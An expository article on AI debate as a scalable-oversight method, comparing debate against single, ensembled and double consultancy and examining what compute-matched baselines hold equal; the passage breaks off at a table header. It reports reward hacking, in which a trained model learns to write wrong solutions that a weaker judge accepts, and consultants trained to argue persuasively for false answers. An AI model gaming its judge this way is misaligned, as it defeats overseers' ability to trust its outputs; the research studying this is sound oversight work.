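# Two independent consultants as a compute-matched baseline for AI debate

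## Debate, consultancy and the extra work that debate does

AI debate is a method for supervising AI models that are more capable than their supervisors. Two strong models argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one strong model. Judges have often done better with debate. But debate also uses more compute because it needs a second speaker, and a second speaker might help for reasons that have little to do with rebutting the first.

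### Judging a stronger model

Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. In a newer variant, another AI model does the scoring. Either way, if the scorer cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, training rewards both.

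Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge that decided the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the trained model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers then had the trained model also act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge ruled. With the critic, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers for much longer, and peak accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 72.6% to 74.7%. The stability matters more than this small gain, since on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

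### What the judge reads

The judge in all these experiments is the weaker model or person who reads what stronger models say and then decides whether an answer is right. How much the judge reads depends on the protocol, as one question shows. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes part of a debate about a short story that the speakers can read and the judge cannot. The question is why a family is travelling together. Answer A is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and answer B is that they want to make money.

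In a debate, two models address the judge, and each can read and answer the other's earlier speeches. Here both give their opening speeches simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other yet. The speaker for A quotes Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community and more than one child. The speaker for B quotes Grampa, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars that his relatives are waiting to inherit. In the second round, after reading B's opening, A's speaker answers that Grampa is airing a personal grievance, not stating the family's purpose. B's speaker, who has read A's opening, answers that Reba is only talking about having children and that the story mentions no religious motive. The judge reads all four speeches and picks an answer.

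In single consultancy, one model argues for one answer and no opponent replies. A judge given the same question might read a speech about Reba's hopes for a community, then a second speech making a similar case. Grampa's money would come up only if the consultant chose to mention it or, in versions that allow questions, if the judge asked.

It matters who picks the consultant's answer. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks it, and picks the wrong one half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They made the consultant wrong this often partly to create a worst case of training on human feedback, with an expert arguing skilfully for something false. They also wanted the judge to start from even odds, as in a debate, where one of the two speakers always defends the right answer. In open consultancy, which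 Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant defends the answer it chose itself, so it is right as often as the model is. This is closer to someone asking a chatbot a question and having to decide whether to believe the reply.

Debate has a similar variant, proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and a second model agrees or disagrees with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this form. In the example of the family in the story, the proposer would work out its own answer, for instance that they are colonists, and argue for it. The critic would then endorse that answer or object to it, and the judge would decide only whether it is right or wrong, instead of choosing between A and B. Neither model is assigned a false answer to defend. Whether this still counts as debate is open to dispute. When Elasky, Nakasako and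 Goyal described the format as non-adversarial in a 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael commented that it sounded like "a scaffolded grader", and that the adversarial setting is the one that oversight research needs to test.

### The gap

The gap is the judge's score under debate minus the judge's score under single consultancy, on the same questions and the same metric. Three studies measured it with assigned answers. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and to judge. Judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with a human consultant, but debate lost its lead when GPT-4 did the arguing (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) chose the most persuasive of 16 model drafts for every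 speech. Human judges scored 88% under debate and 78% under consultancy, and model judges scored 76% and 54%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only models as judges. Debate outperformed assigned consultancy across the tasks. The first two studies hid the source story from the judge, who saw only the passages that the speakers quoted. The third hid the source in three tasks, where the answer lay in an article, and let the judge see everything the speakers saw in the other six.

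Human judges have continued to do better with debate than with consultancy. In the human study of *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people who judged factual claims did 10% better overall with two opposed AI advisers than with one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, and asked people for their answers before and after. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, but barely changed among those who dealt with a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate readers therefore started ten points behind and finished about nine ahead. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved with debate, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall just short of statistical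 significance.

All of these studies measure two speakers against one.

### Four things that change at once

Debate differs from single consultancy in at least four ways. It uses more computation, gives the judge arguments for both answers, lets the judge compare those arguments side by side, and lets each speaker reply to the other. If debate outperforms a single consultant, any of these differences could be the cause, alone or in combination, and the size of the lead doesn't show which.

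One possible explanation for debate's advantage over consultancy is that it uses more computation, and the early studies controlled for part of this. Michael and colleagues let a consultant write 1,500 characters a round and each debater 750. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, with 300 for a consultant's speech and 150 for a debater's. These limits give the judge a similar amount to read under both protocols, but they do not equalise the computation models use to write it. With 16 drafts per speech and three rounds, two debaters produce 96 drafts and one consultant produces 48, although the consultant's may be twice as long. Whether the two protocols use the same amount of computation therefore depends on whether one counts drafts or words. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every speaker had 150 words a turn, so a pair of debaters could present twice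 as much argument as a consultant. The volume of text cannot explain every result. The human debates that Michael and colleagues collected were only 68% as long as the consultancies, because judges felt ready to stop sooner, yet those judges were still more accurate.

A stronger candidate is that the judge hears a case for each answer. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in their human consultancies to the judge never getting the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate fixes this, but a second consultant assigned to the other answer might too, since they would have every reason to quote the missing passage, even without reading the first consultant's speech. A side experiment by Khan and colleagues is consistent with this: their model judges did better when the speakers could only quote from the story than when they could quote and argue. At least when the judge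 can't see the source, then, some of what a second speaker contributes may simply be a second set of quotations.

Comparison is a separate matter from having both arguments somewhere on file. A judge with one speech in hand has to decide whether it is good enough, with nothing to hold it against. Suppose the judge sides with the consultant with probability $a$ when the consultant is right and $b$ when the consultant is wrong. Under assigned consultancy the judge's accuracy is

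$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}.$$

A trusting judge has a high $a$ and an equally high $b$, which cancel, so a judge who believes everything scores exactly 50%, however good the consultant is. Khan's model judges scored 54% under consultancy, not far above that. In a debate, the same judge faces two speakers who cannot both be right and has to choose between them on some basis other than trust. Again, this would happen whether or not the speakers had read each other's arguments.

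That leaves replies, which are the part that the theory of debate is about. The 2026 post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* gives the argument in the language of complexity theory. A lone consultant can hand the judge a solution $x$ with evidence that the judge, $V$, is able to check. In symbols, $\exists x\, V(x)$: there is a solution that passes the check. Problems of this kind make up the class NP. An opponent adds a condition, since the solution must now survive every possible rebuttal $y$:

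$$\exists x\, \forall y\, V(x, y).$$

Each further turn adds another layer, and with enough turns and perfect players, a judge with limited computing power could supervise every problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger than NP. The order of the symbols matters because the rebuttal $y$ comes after $x$ and may depend on it, so the opponent can look for the one faulty step in a long solution. A consultant who has never seen $x$ cannot target that step.

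It is doubtful how much of this the experiments above could have detected. Most of them offered two answers, so a case for B was already a case against A, and replies could add less than they would with a long proof or a program. Results from varying the number of rounds also hint that replies added little. When debaters speak simultaneously, the first round contains no replies, so a one-round debate is nearly the same as two independent consultancies. Khan and colleagues got their best accuracy from model judges after only one or two rounds. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. Neither team was testing the effect of replies, however, and a debater who expects an opponent may write differently from a consultant who does not. The models may also have been poor at rebuttal. In the 2023 study, judges rated how well debaters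 engaged with their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6 while the human debaters averaged 2.5.

Of the four, only replies require a debate. If the other three account for the gap, an overseer could get the same benefit from two separate runs of one model, and the gap would not be evidence for the theory. The natural control is to add a second consultant and keep the two apart, so that the judge receives two speakers' worth of work but neither speaker sees what the other wrote. Published results differ on whether this closes the gap. Arnesen and colleagues found that two such consultants closed most of it. Elasky and colleagues, whose judges could see the whole problem, found that a second consultant did not help with one pair of models and made results worse with another. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that the judge was more accurate with two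 separate consultants than with a debate in six of eight comparisons.

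## What a compute-matched comparison holds equal

The experiments behind these conflicting results all added a second consultant, but they did not hold the same quantity equal. Arnesen and colleagues gave two consultants as many speeches as two debaters. Elasky and colleagues set out to match the computation used to produce answers. The term "compute-matched" means little unless readers know what the researchers counted, because protocols that match on one measure often differ on others.

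### What there is to count

The coarsest measure is the number of answers. The experimenter supplies the answers to a multiple-choice question, but on a programming problem a model has to write a whole solution before the arguing can begin. One can also count speeches. A debate in which each side speaks twice has four speeches, as do two consultants who speak twice each. But this count leaves out the length of the speeches and any reasoning done before them. In the proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the critic reasons step by step about whether to agree with the proposer before the first speech round.

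Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a finer measure, but they cost different amounts to read and write. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models used, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Debaters have to read each other's arguments, so if two debaters and two consultants write the same number of tokens, the debaters will have read more.

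A compute-matched comparison should also count the judge's compute. The judge is normally a small, cheap model, but not always. GPT-4, the strongest judge that Jiang and colleagues tried, costs $30 per million tokens read, so a speech by Claude Sonnet 4 costs twice as much to judge as to write. The number of verdicts matters too. In the same study, the judge ruled on every debate twice, once with each speaker presented first, and the researchers averaged the two results. For two consultants, they picked one order at random and had the judge rule once. Debate therefore got twice the judging, although the speakers had equal numbers of turns. Averaging over both orders also removes a judge's preference for whoever comes first more reliably than picking one order at random.

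Finally, the judge may see only a fraction of what the models wrote. Khan and colleagues, for example, generated 16 drafts per speech, and in some of their February 2026 experiments Elasky and Nakasako likewise kept the highest-scoring of four drafts. In such cases it is natural to equalise the number of candidates searched, as in the 2026 experiments on image environments.

### Four versions of the control

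In all four versions of the two-consultant control, the consultants work separately and cannot reply to each other. The versions differ in how many of debate's other three advantages they reproduce: additional computation, a case for each answer, and the chance to compare the cases side by side.

Ensembled consultancy reproduces the fewest. Take the story about the travelling family again. One consultant argues in two speeches that the family are missionaries, and the judge states a probability that this is right. In a separate run, another consultant argues that they want money, and the judge, with no memory of the earlier run, states a probability for that. The experimenters then average the two results. If $p_A$ is the judge's probability for answer A after hearing A's consultant, and $p_B$ is the probability for B after hearing B's, the combined probability of A is

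$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_B)}{2},$$

which is above one half exactly when $p_A$ is greater than $p_B$. A judge who is 80% sure of the missionaries after one run and 70% sure of the money after the other ends up at 55% for the missionaries. If the judge is too trusting, and adds the same amount to the probability of whatever the current speaker is defending, that amount cancels out. This is useful because judges often are too trusting: the GPT-4-Turbo judge that Arnesen and colleagues started from agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, when the consultant was right only half the time. They retrained it for that reason.

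Ensembled consultancy therefore has as many speeches as the debate and a case for each answer. However, the judge never compares Reba's hopes for a community with Grampa's hundred million dollars side by side. The judge gives a separate numerical verdict after hearing each case, and someone else averages the two. A debate requires only one verdict.

Double consultancy with opposed assigned sides fixes both problems. The judge reads the same four speeches in one transcript and gives a single verdict, so the design matches debate in speeches, sides, comparison and verdicts. The remaining difference is that a consultant's second speech adds to its own case, while a debater's can answer the opponent. In principle this is the cleanest of the four designs, and Arnesen and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy between it and debate as a measure of refutation.

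However, Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win debates and their consultants to win single consultancies, then used the same consultants in the double version without further training. The two protocols therefore differ both in what the speakers can read and in what they were trained to do. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training may account for debate's remaining lead, at least in the fully trained models. Their design is better at showing that replies add little than at showing that they add something. A small difference between the protocols puts a rough upper limit on the value of replies, unless the training effect happened to work against debate.

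In double consultancy with own answers, two consultants separately solve the problem, and each defends its own solution rather than an assigned one. The judge rules on each solution in turn, so both can be right or both wrong. This setup matches debate in the number of speakers and speeches, but the judge may not hear opposing cases, because two runs of one model may well agree. In the February 2026 experiments, both runs of GPT-5-mini solved the problem in 82% of the programming rounds and 44% of the rounds with abstract grid puzzles. When both are right, the second consultant has no reason to argue against the first one's solution, and comparing the two speeches can't expose an error. A proposer-critic debate doesn't guarantee an opposing case either, since the critic can agree with the proposer, but the critic has at least looked at the answer that the judge must rule on.

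How closely this control matches a debate depends on the debate's format. Elasky and Nakasako compared it with a debate between two proposers who, like the consultants, each wrote one solution, spoke twice and received a verdict. The only difference was whether they could read each other's work, which makes this about as tight a comparison as anyone has run with self-chosen answers. The team later dropped that format, concluding that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each only on the quality of its own solution. In their later study with Goyal, they compared the same control with a proposer-critic debate, which has only one solution.

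Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of agreement by keeping only cases in which the consultants disagreed. They paired different models, such as GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, on expert-level multiple-choice questions, and kept the 620 cases in which the two gave different answers and exactly one was right. Each consultant then argued for its own answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both sets. In the debate, the same two models defended the same answers for five turns, but could see each other's arguments. As with assigned sides, the judge can compare a case for each answer under both protocols, but here each model defends the answer it chose. The remaining differences are again the debaters' replies to each other, plus the extra round of judging for debates.

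Because of the filter, results on contested questions can't show whether a judge would notice that both models are wrong, which is arguably the case an overseer should worry about most. The filter also requires an answer key. In real use, an overseer could see that two models disagree but couldn't select only the disagreements in which one of them is right.

### A ledger with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, only to show how the token counts change relative to each other. A question is 500 tokens long. A model uses 4,000 tokens to solve it, including a 500-token solution that others can read. A critic spends 1,500 tokens on its opening stance, all of them visible. Each speech is 300 tokens, and both debaters speak simultaneously in each of two rounds. Before every speech, the speakers read everything available to them. The judge writes 1,000 tokens per verdict and,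 in double consultancy, rereads both transcripts for each of the two verdicts.

| Tokens (invented) | Single consultancy | Double consultancy, own answers | Proposer-critic debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Writing the critic's stance | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Writing speeches | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Writing verdicts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **All writing** | **5,600** | **11,200** | **7,700** |
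| Reading by speakers | 2,800 | 5,600 | 12,700 |
| Reading by the judge | 1,600 | 5,400 | 3,700 |
| **All writing and reading** | **10,000** | **22,200** | **24,100** |

Double consultancy and debate have the same number of speeches. Double consultancy writes 45% more tokens, mainly because it produces two solutions, while the critic in a debate reads the existing solution and takes a position on it, which in this example takes less than half the tokens. The judge also writes twice as much in double consultancy because it gives two verdicts. When reading is counted too, debate uses more tokens overall, since its speakers read more than twice as much as the consultants. But written tokens are priced higher than read ones, so at Claude Sonnet 4's prices the two consultants cost about 15.5 cents and the proposer and critic about 13.9 cents, excluding the judge.

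Elasky and colleagues describe their second consultant as a way of matching the computation spent on generating answers. But their control generates two answers while their debate generates one, so the control seems to use more computation than the debate. If that count is right, it strengthens their argument. They found that a second consultant did not close the gap, and this is stronger evidence against computation as the explanation if the control had more of it than the debate.

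The size of the overshoot depends heavily on the critic, though. When a reader asked how they had arrived at good judges and critics, Elasky and colleagues said their prompts included advice to try solving the problem independently before looking at the proposed answer. A critic that follows this advice might write 4,000 tokens for its stance instead of 1,500. The speakers would then write 9,200 tokens under both protocols, so the control would match at least on the number of tokens they write.

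By the same figures, an opening-only debate, in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first stance, takes 6,500 tokens of writing and 10,500 tokens in all. An ordinary single consultancy, with its two speeches, takes 5,600 and 10,000, so the two are close to compute-matched without a second consultant. Elasky and colleagues found that opening-only debate did about as well as the full version, so extra computation seems a weaker explanation for their results than one might assume from the presence of a second speaker. The match would be worse if the critic reasoned for longer.

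### Whether anyone has counted tokens

Actual token counts would settle much of the question of whether the two protocols use equal compute, but none of the three papers that compare double consultancy with judged debate reports token totals for both in its main text. Arnesen and colleagues fix the number of speeches, and Elasky and colleagues also fix a budget for each speech. For debate, Jiang and colleagues cap each response at 800 tokens, including the model's private reasoning, and each argument at 150 words. A cap doesn't show how much a model actually used, and models vary widely in how much they write before they reach a conclusion. Readers could partly reconstruct the token counts for the study by Elasky and colleagues, whose released materials include the stored outputs of each round.

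A research group called Arcadia Alignment did match on tokens, but with a different control. In its experiments, a proposer (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote many solutions to programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. A weaker judge scored the solutions, and the researchers measured how often the ones it favoured were correct. They then added a critic and, in some runs, a rebuttal to the critic. To test whether these extra rounds helped only because they added tokens, the researchers removed the critic and let the proposer think for longer, with a token budget as large as the longest transcript of critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but longer thinking did better on the formal proofs.

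Giving a single proposer a longer thinking budget is in one respect a stricter test of computation than adding a second consultant, because the model can use the extra tokens on the problem itself, where they might be most useful. But it doesn't isolate the effect of replies, because it also removes the second speaker and the opposing case. It matches the length of one line of argument, but not the number of lines the researchers generated or the number of times they asked the judge for a score. For each question, they drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That takes about 52,500 model calls, costing roughly $500, while the version without a critic takes 50 calls.

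### Discussion against repeated sampling

Equal-compute tests are more common in a neighbouring field, in which several models discuss a question and then vote, without a judge. The alternative is to sample one model several times and take the most common answer, which, like double consultancy, uses the computation without any exchange. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the two methods with 23 small open models. In the discussions, three copies of a model answered, then read one another's answers and revised their own, giving nine responses over three rounds. The control was a majority vote over nine independent responses. Averaged over four tasks with 100 problems each, a single response was right 80.4% of the time, discussion 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Voting was clearly ahead on one task, a set of commonsense questions (80.6% against 78.3%), and the two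 were indistinguishable on the other three. The models wrote only 1.06 times as many tokens in discussion as in voting, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because the models had to reread one another's answers. Long transcripts had at first exceeded the amount of text some models could take in, and until the researchers corrected this, discussion appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting.

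Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, charged for the reading directly. They gave each model a fixed window of $W$ tokens for reading and reasoning together. With a question of $q$ tokens, $n$ models whose messages average $m$ tokens, and a small overhead $c$, each model has

$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

tokens left to think with, so every additional participant leaves less room for reasoning. On these terms, voting over independent samples matched or beat discussion in 93% of 980 settings, and discussion was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The difference nearly vanished when the window was large. Neither study had a weaker judge who might be fooled, and a vote only helps if the right answer is the most common one, so their results bear on what extra samples are worth and not on whether a judge can tell good arguments from bad. Even within this field the result depends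 on the accounting. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and others in which discussion came out ahead, and there each model had a context allowance of its own.

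## The case that two consultants recover most of debate's advantage

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues devised ensembled and double consultancy as extra baselines for an experiment that mainly tested whether training models to win debates makes a judge more accurate. Results from these baselines suggested that most of debate's lead over a single consultant had little to do with the debaters answering each other.

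### The task, the judge and the speakers

The questions came from the harder part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with their training data, which left 433. On each question, one speaker defended the right answer and the other defended the wrong answer that the dataset's annotators had marked as the best distractor. The speakers could read the whole story, often more than 10,000 tokens long, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted. A tag on each quotation showed whether it appeared in the story.

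Each debate had two simultaneous turns. Consultants also spoke twice and were told to present new material in their second speech.

The judge for all the protocols was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo. Before fine-tuning, the model sided with the consultant 72% of the time. To correct this, the researchers trained it on human judges' verdicts in about 1,600 transcripts from the earlier studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right.

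The speakers were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate speeches by human debaters and by GPT-4. Self-play followed, in which a model argued against a copy of itself. At each turn one side wrote two alternative speeches instead of one, and the debate continued separately from each, so that a two-turn debate ended in four different transcripts. The judge ruled on all four. A speech's score $C$ was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side, averaged over the transcripts that contained the speech. Training then pushed the model to prefer speech 0 over speech 1 with probability

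$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (C_0 - C_1)}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in score counts. For debaters $\gamma$ was 7, so if one speech left the judge 80% confident and the alternative left the judge 60% confident, the model learned to favour the first about 80% of the time. The reward never depended on which answer was right. Consultants went through the same procedure, except that the judge scored each consultant's speeches with no opposing case in view.

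### Where the nine points come from

The researchers tested speakers saved at several stages of training and averaged the judge's accuracy across them. They also split the questions by difficulty, asking the debate model before self-play to pick an answer to defend. They counted a question as easy if the model picked the right answer, which it did 66% of the time, and as hard otherwise.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
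|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy, opposed assigned sides | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Over all questions, debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Hearing a second consultant in a separate run accounts for four of those points, reading both consultants together for another three, and debate itself for the last two. Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap. Because these figures are rounded, debate's own contribution could be anything from one point to three. Weighting the more precise figures for easy and hard questions by their shares gives a contribution of about 1.5 points, with double consultancy closing about 7.5 of 9.0.

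Debate beats single consultancy by 9.0 points on both easy and hard questions, but double consultancy closes 8.7 points of that gap on the easy questions and only 5.3 on the hard ones. Almost all of debate's remaining lead therefore comes from questions on which the model's own first choice was wrong, and an overseer has most reason to worry about those. However, there were only about 147 hard questions, so debate's 3.7-point lead over double consultancy on them amounts to five or six questions and could be due to chance.

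Arnesen and colleagues attribute the first four points mainly to unequal evidence. Often the story contains a passage that strongly supports one answer but no comparable passage for the other. A judge who hears only one consultant has to guess how good the missing case would have been, and the judge in single consultancy was instructed to reason this way. With a second consultant, the judge can read that case instead of guessing. Some of the four points may also come from averaging out a bias in the judge. The retrained judge was, if anything, too sceptical at first, since it sided with the least trained consultants only 36% of the time.

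The next gain, three points from ensembled to double consultancy, is the easiest to interpret. The same consultants produce the speeches in both, so the gain must come from the judge comparing the two cases side by side.

The researchers had expected the last two points to measure refutation. Because the lead was so small, they concluded that either the debaters were not meaningfully refuting each other or the judge gained nothing from the refutations.

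### Debates with no replies

A further experiment by Arnesen and colleagues supports this conclusion. They trained separate models for single-turn debates, in which each debater speaks once without having read the other's speech. Judges were as accurate on these as on two-turn debates. If replies had been helping judges, accuracy should have been lower without them.

The transcripts suggest one reason why it didn't. In a sample debate between two copies of the fully trained model, the question is what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend. One debater answers that he wanted to live with her for a while, and the other that he wanted to marry her forever. The debater arguing for marriage quotes a line from a proposal the man has rehearsed, in which he says he needs a wife "for at least a year or two". The opponent replies that this quotation is not in the story, then gives identical wording as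 the correct version. A judge could see from the tag that the original quotation was genuine. The opponent had also dismissed "Debater B's quote" in the opening speech, before Debater B had said anything. Rebuttals like these don't help a judge find the right answer, so the result may reflect the behavior of these debaters more than the value of replies in general.

The one-turn results are also decent evidence that extra computation doesn't close the gap on this task. Ensembled and double consultancy have four speeches and single consultancy has two, so the amount of argument could explain their advantage. But judges were about as accurate on one-turn consultancies as on two-turn ones. A one-turn double consultancy has two speeches, one for each answer, while an ordinary single consultancy has two speeches for the same answer. If one-turn double consultancy keeps the accuracy of the longer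 version, then most of the seven points remain when the number of speeches is equal. The judge gains from hearing the other side, and a second speech from the same side adds very little. This comparison does involve separately trained models, and it counts speeches, not tokens.

### Why Arnesen and colleagues still prefer debate

Despite these results, the researchers recommend debate over two consultants, because the judge in debate became more accurate as the debaters improved. Self-play raised the debate model's win rate against the other saved versions from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points over the same training ($p < 10^{-6}$). The consultants also became more persuasive, and the share of verdicts in their favour rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. If this pattern holds for stronger models, debate's lead over two consultants should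 grow.

Training made the consultants better at advocacy, meaning argument that a speaker would make whether or not the answer was right. Let $a$ again be the probability that the judge sides with a consultant who is right, and $b$ the probability that the judge sides with one who is wrong. The consultant's win rate is $(a + b)/2$ and the judge's accuracy is $(a + 1 - b)/2$. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68% while the win rate rose from 36% to 50%, then $a$ went from 54% to 68% and $b$ from 18% to 32%. The consultants therefore became 14 points more convincing whether they were right or wrong.

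The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the debaters that had only learned by imitation. The consultants used 70% fewer quotations by the end of training, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first, despite instructions to present new material. The debaters' skills also carried over better to another judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Across the versions saved during training, the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Part of what the consultants learned seems to have been specific to one judge.

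Arnesen and colleagues attribute this to training against a rival. A judge who hears nothing else may accept an unsupported assertion, but the assertion looks weak beside a speech full of genuine quotations, so debaters have a reason to look for evidence in the story. This explanation is plausible and fits both the quotation counts and the accuracy trend.

However, the argument is about training. The consultants had trained only to win alone, so the last two points mix the effect of training with the effect of replies.

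The one-turn experiment separates these effects better than the main one. With a single turn each, debate and double consultancy are the same at evaluation, and only the speakers' training differs. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate on both. From the halfway point on, every saved debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every saved consultancy model, and the difference was significant except against the final consultancy model. So debate training can produce a lead over double consultancy without any replies. It could account for all of the last two points in the main experiment, though replies may also have contributed a little.

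A one-turn debate is in effect a double consultancy whose speakers were trained to compete for a single verdict, and it did as well as the two-turn debate. This suggests that an overseer should make speakers compete for the judge's approval during training, but has no clear reason to let them read each other's arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected refutation to be a main source of debate's strength, but the experiment gives little support for this.

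The results also leave open whether consultants can improve. In the one-turn version, the judge's accuracy tended to rise with the consultants' skill under both single and ensembled consultancy, but the trends were too noisy to be significant. The finding that debaters improve the judge's accuracy is much firmer than the finding that consultants don't. The value of replies in training may also depend on the judge. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an extra rebuttal turn was more useful when the judge was weaker.

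### How far the result reaches

All of this comes from one task, which favours a second consultant because they may only need to find and quote the decisive passage. Where the judge can see all the material, a second consultant may have no new evidence to supply, and Elasky and colleagues found that adding one did not close the gap on programming problems.

Debate's record is also weaker on such tasks. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with asking the judge the question directly, and debate did better where the text was hidden but had mixed results elsewhere. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers who worked on the self-play experiment acknowledged the lack of positive results on other kinds of question and said that current models "aren't really that great at judging and debating".

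Assigning the consultants opposing answers also matters. Because exactly one of the two answers is right, the judge can pick the better-supported one without establishing that it is correct. If consultants choose their own answers, the judge can't assume that exactly one is right.

It is less clear that people benefit from two separate cases as this judge did. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used much the same design with human writers and judges, giving the judges one argument for each answer and no replies. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either. However, the judges had limited time to look at the story,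 and the comparison was with having no arguments, not with hearing a single consultant. The results are consistent with the later work's finding that replies add little, but they do not show whether two consultants are better than one.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison. In the study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a condition the researchers liken to double consultancy. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. Reading the arguments did make people less inclined to adopt the chatbot's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. This is useful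 for oversight, where the main danger is trusting a model when it is mistaken. But reading both sides also left people's final confidence less well matched to their accuracy.

The size of the speakers is another reason not to generalise from the small effect of replies. Llama-3-8B was a much weaker model than the GPT-4-Turbo judge, and its only advantage was that it could read the story. Scalable oversight is meant for speakers that reason better than the judge and can find flaws the judge would miss. A debater that denies that a quotation exists and then repeats it word for word is weak evidence of how well such a speaker could use a reply.

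## The case that a second consultant adds argument but no check

Elasky and colleagues found the opposite in May 2026, in an experiment where the speakers did reason better than the judge and the judge could see everything the speakers saw. They showed weaker models a problem and a stronger model's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. A critic helped some of these judges a great deal. On programming problems, where the researchers also tried two consultants, the second consultant provided little or none of that help.

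### Debate with nothing hidden

The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition tasks in which a solution counts as right if it passes hidden tests. The others were ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and reproduce the correct output grid exactly. A program can check whether the judge was right on both kinds of problem. Elasky and colleagues reported dropping several other datasets they had tried, including the programming set BigCodeBench, because too many of the answer labels were wrong.

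The researchers compared proposer-critic debate with open single consultancy. The critic was a second copy of the proposer's model, and after it took its first position, both argued for further rounds. For the programming problems, the researchers told the critic that both participants could win if the solution was right and the critic agreed with it. Where possible, they reused the same initial solutions in both protocols, so that debate could not do better just by starting from better ones.

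They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. For either kind, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. These combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the $F_1$ for right solutions and the $F_1$ for wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because the $F_1$ for wrong solutions is zero. A point below means 0.01 of macro-F1, unless the text says otherwise.

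| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Single consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
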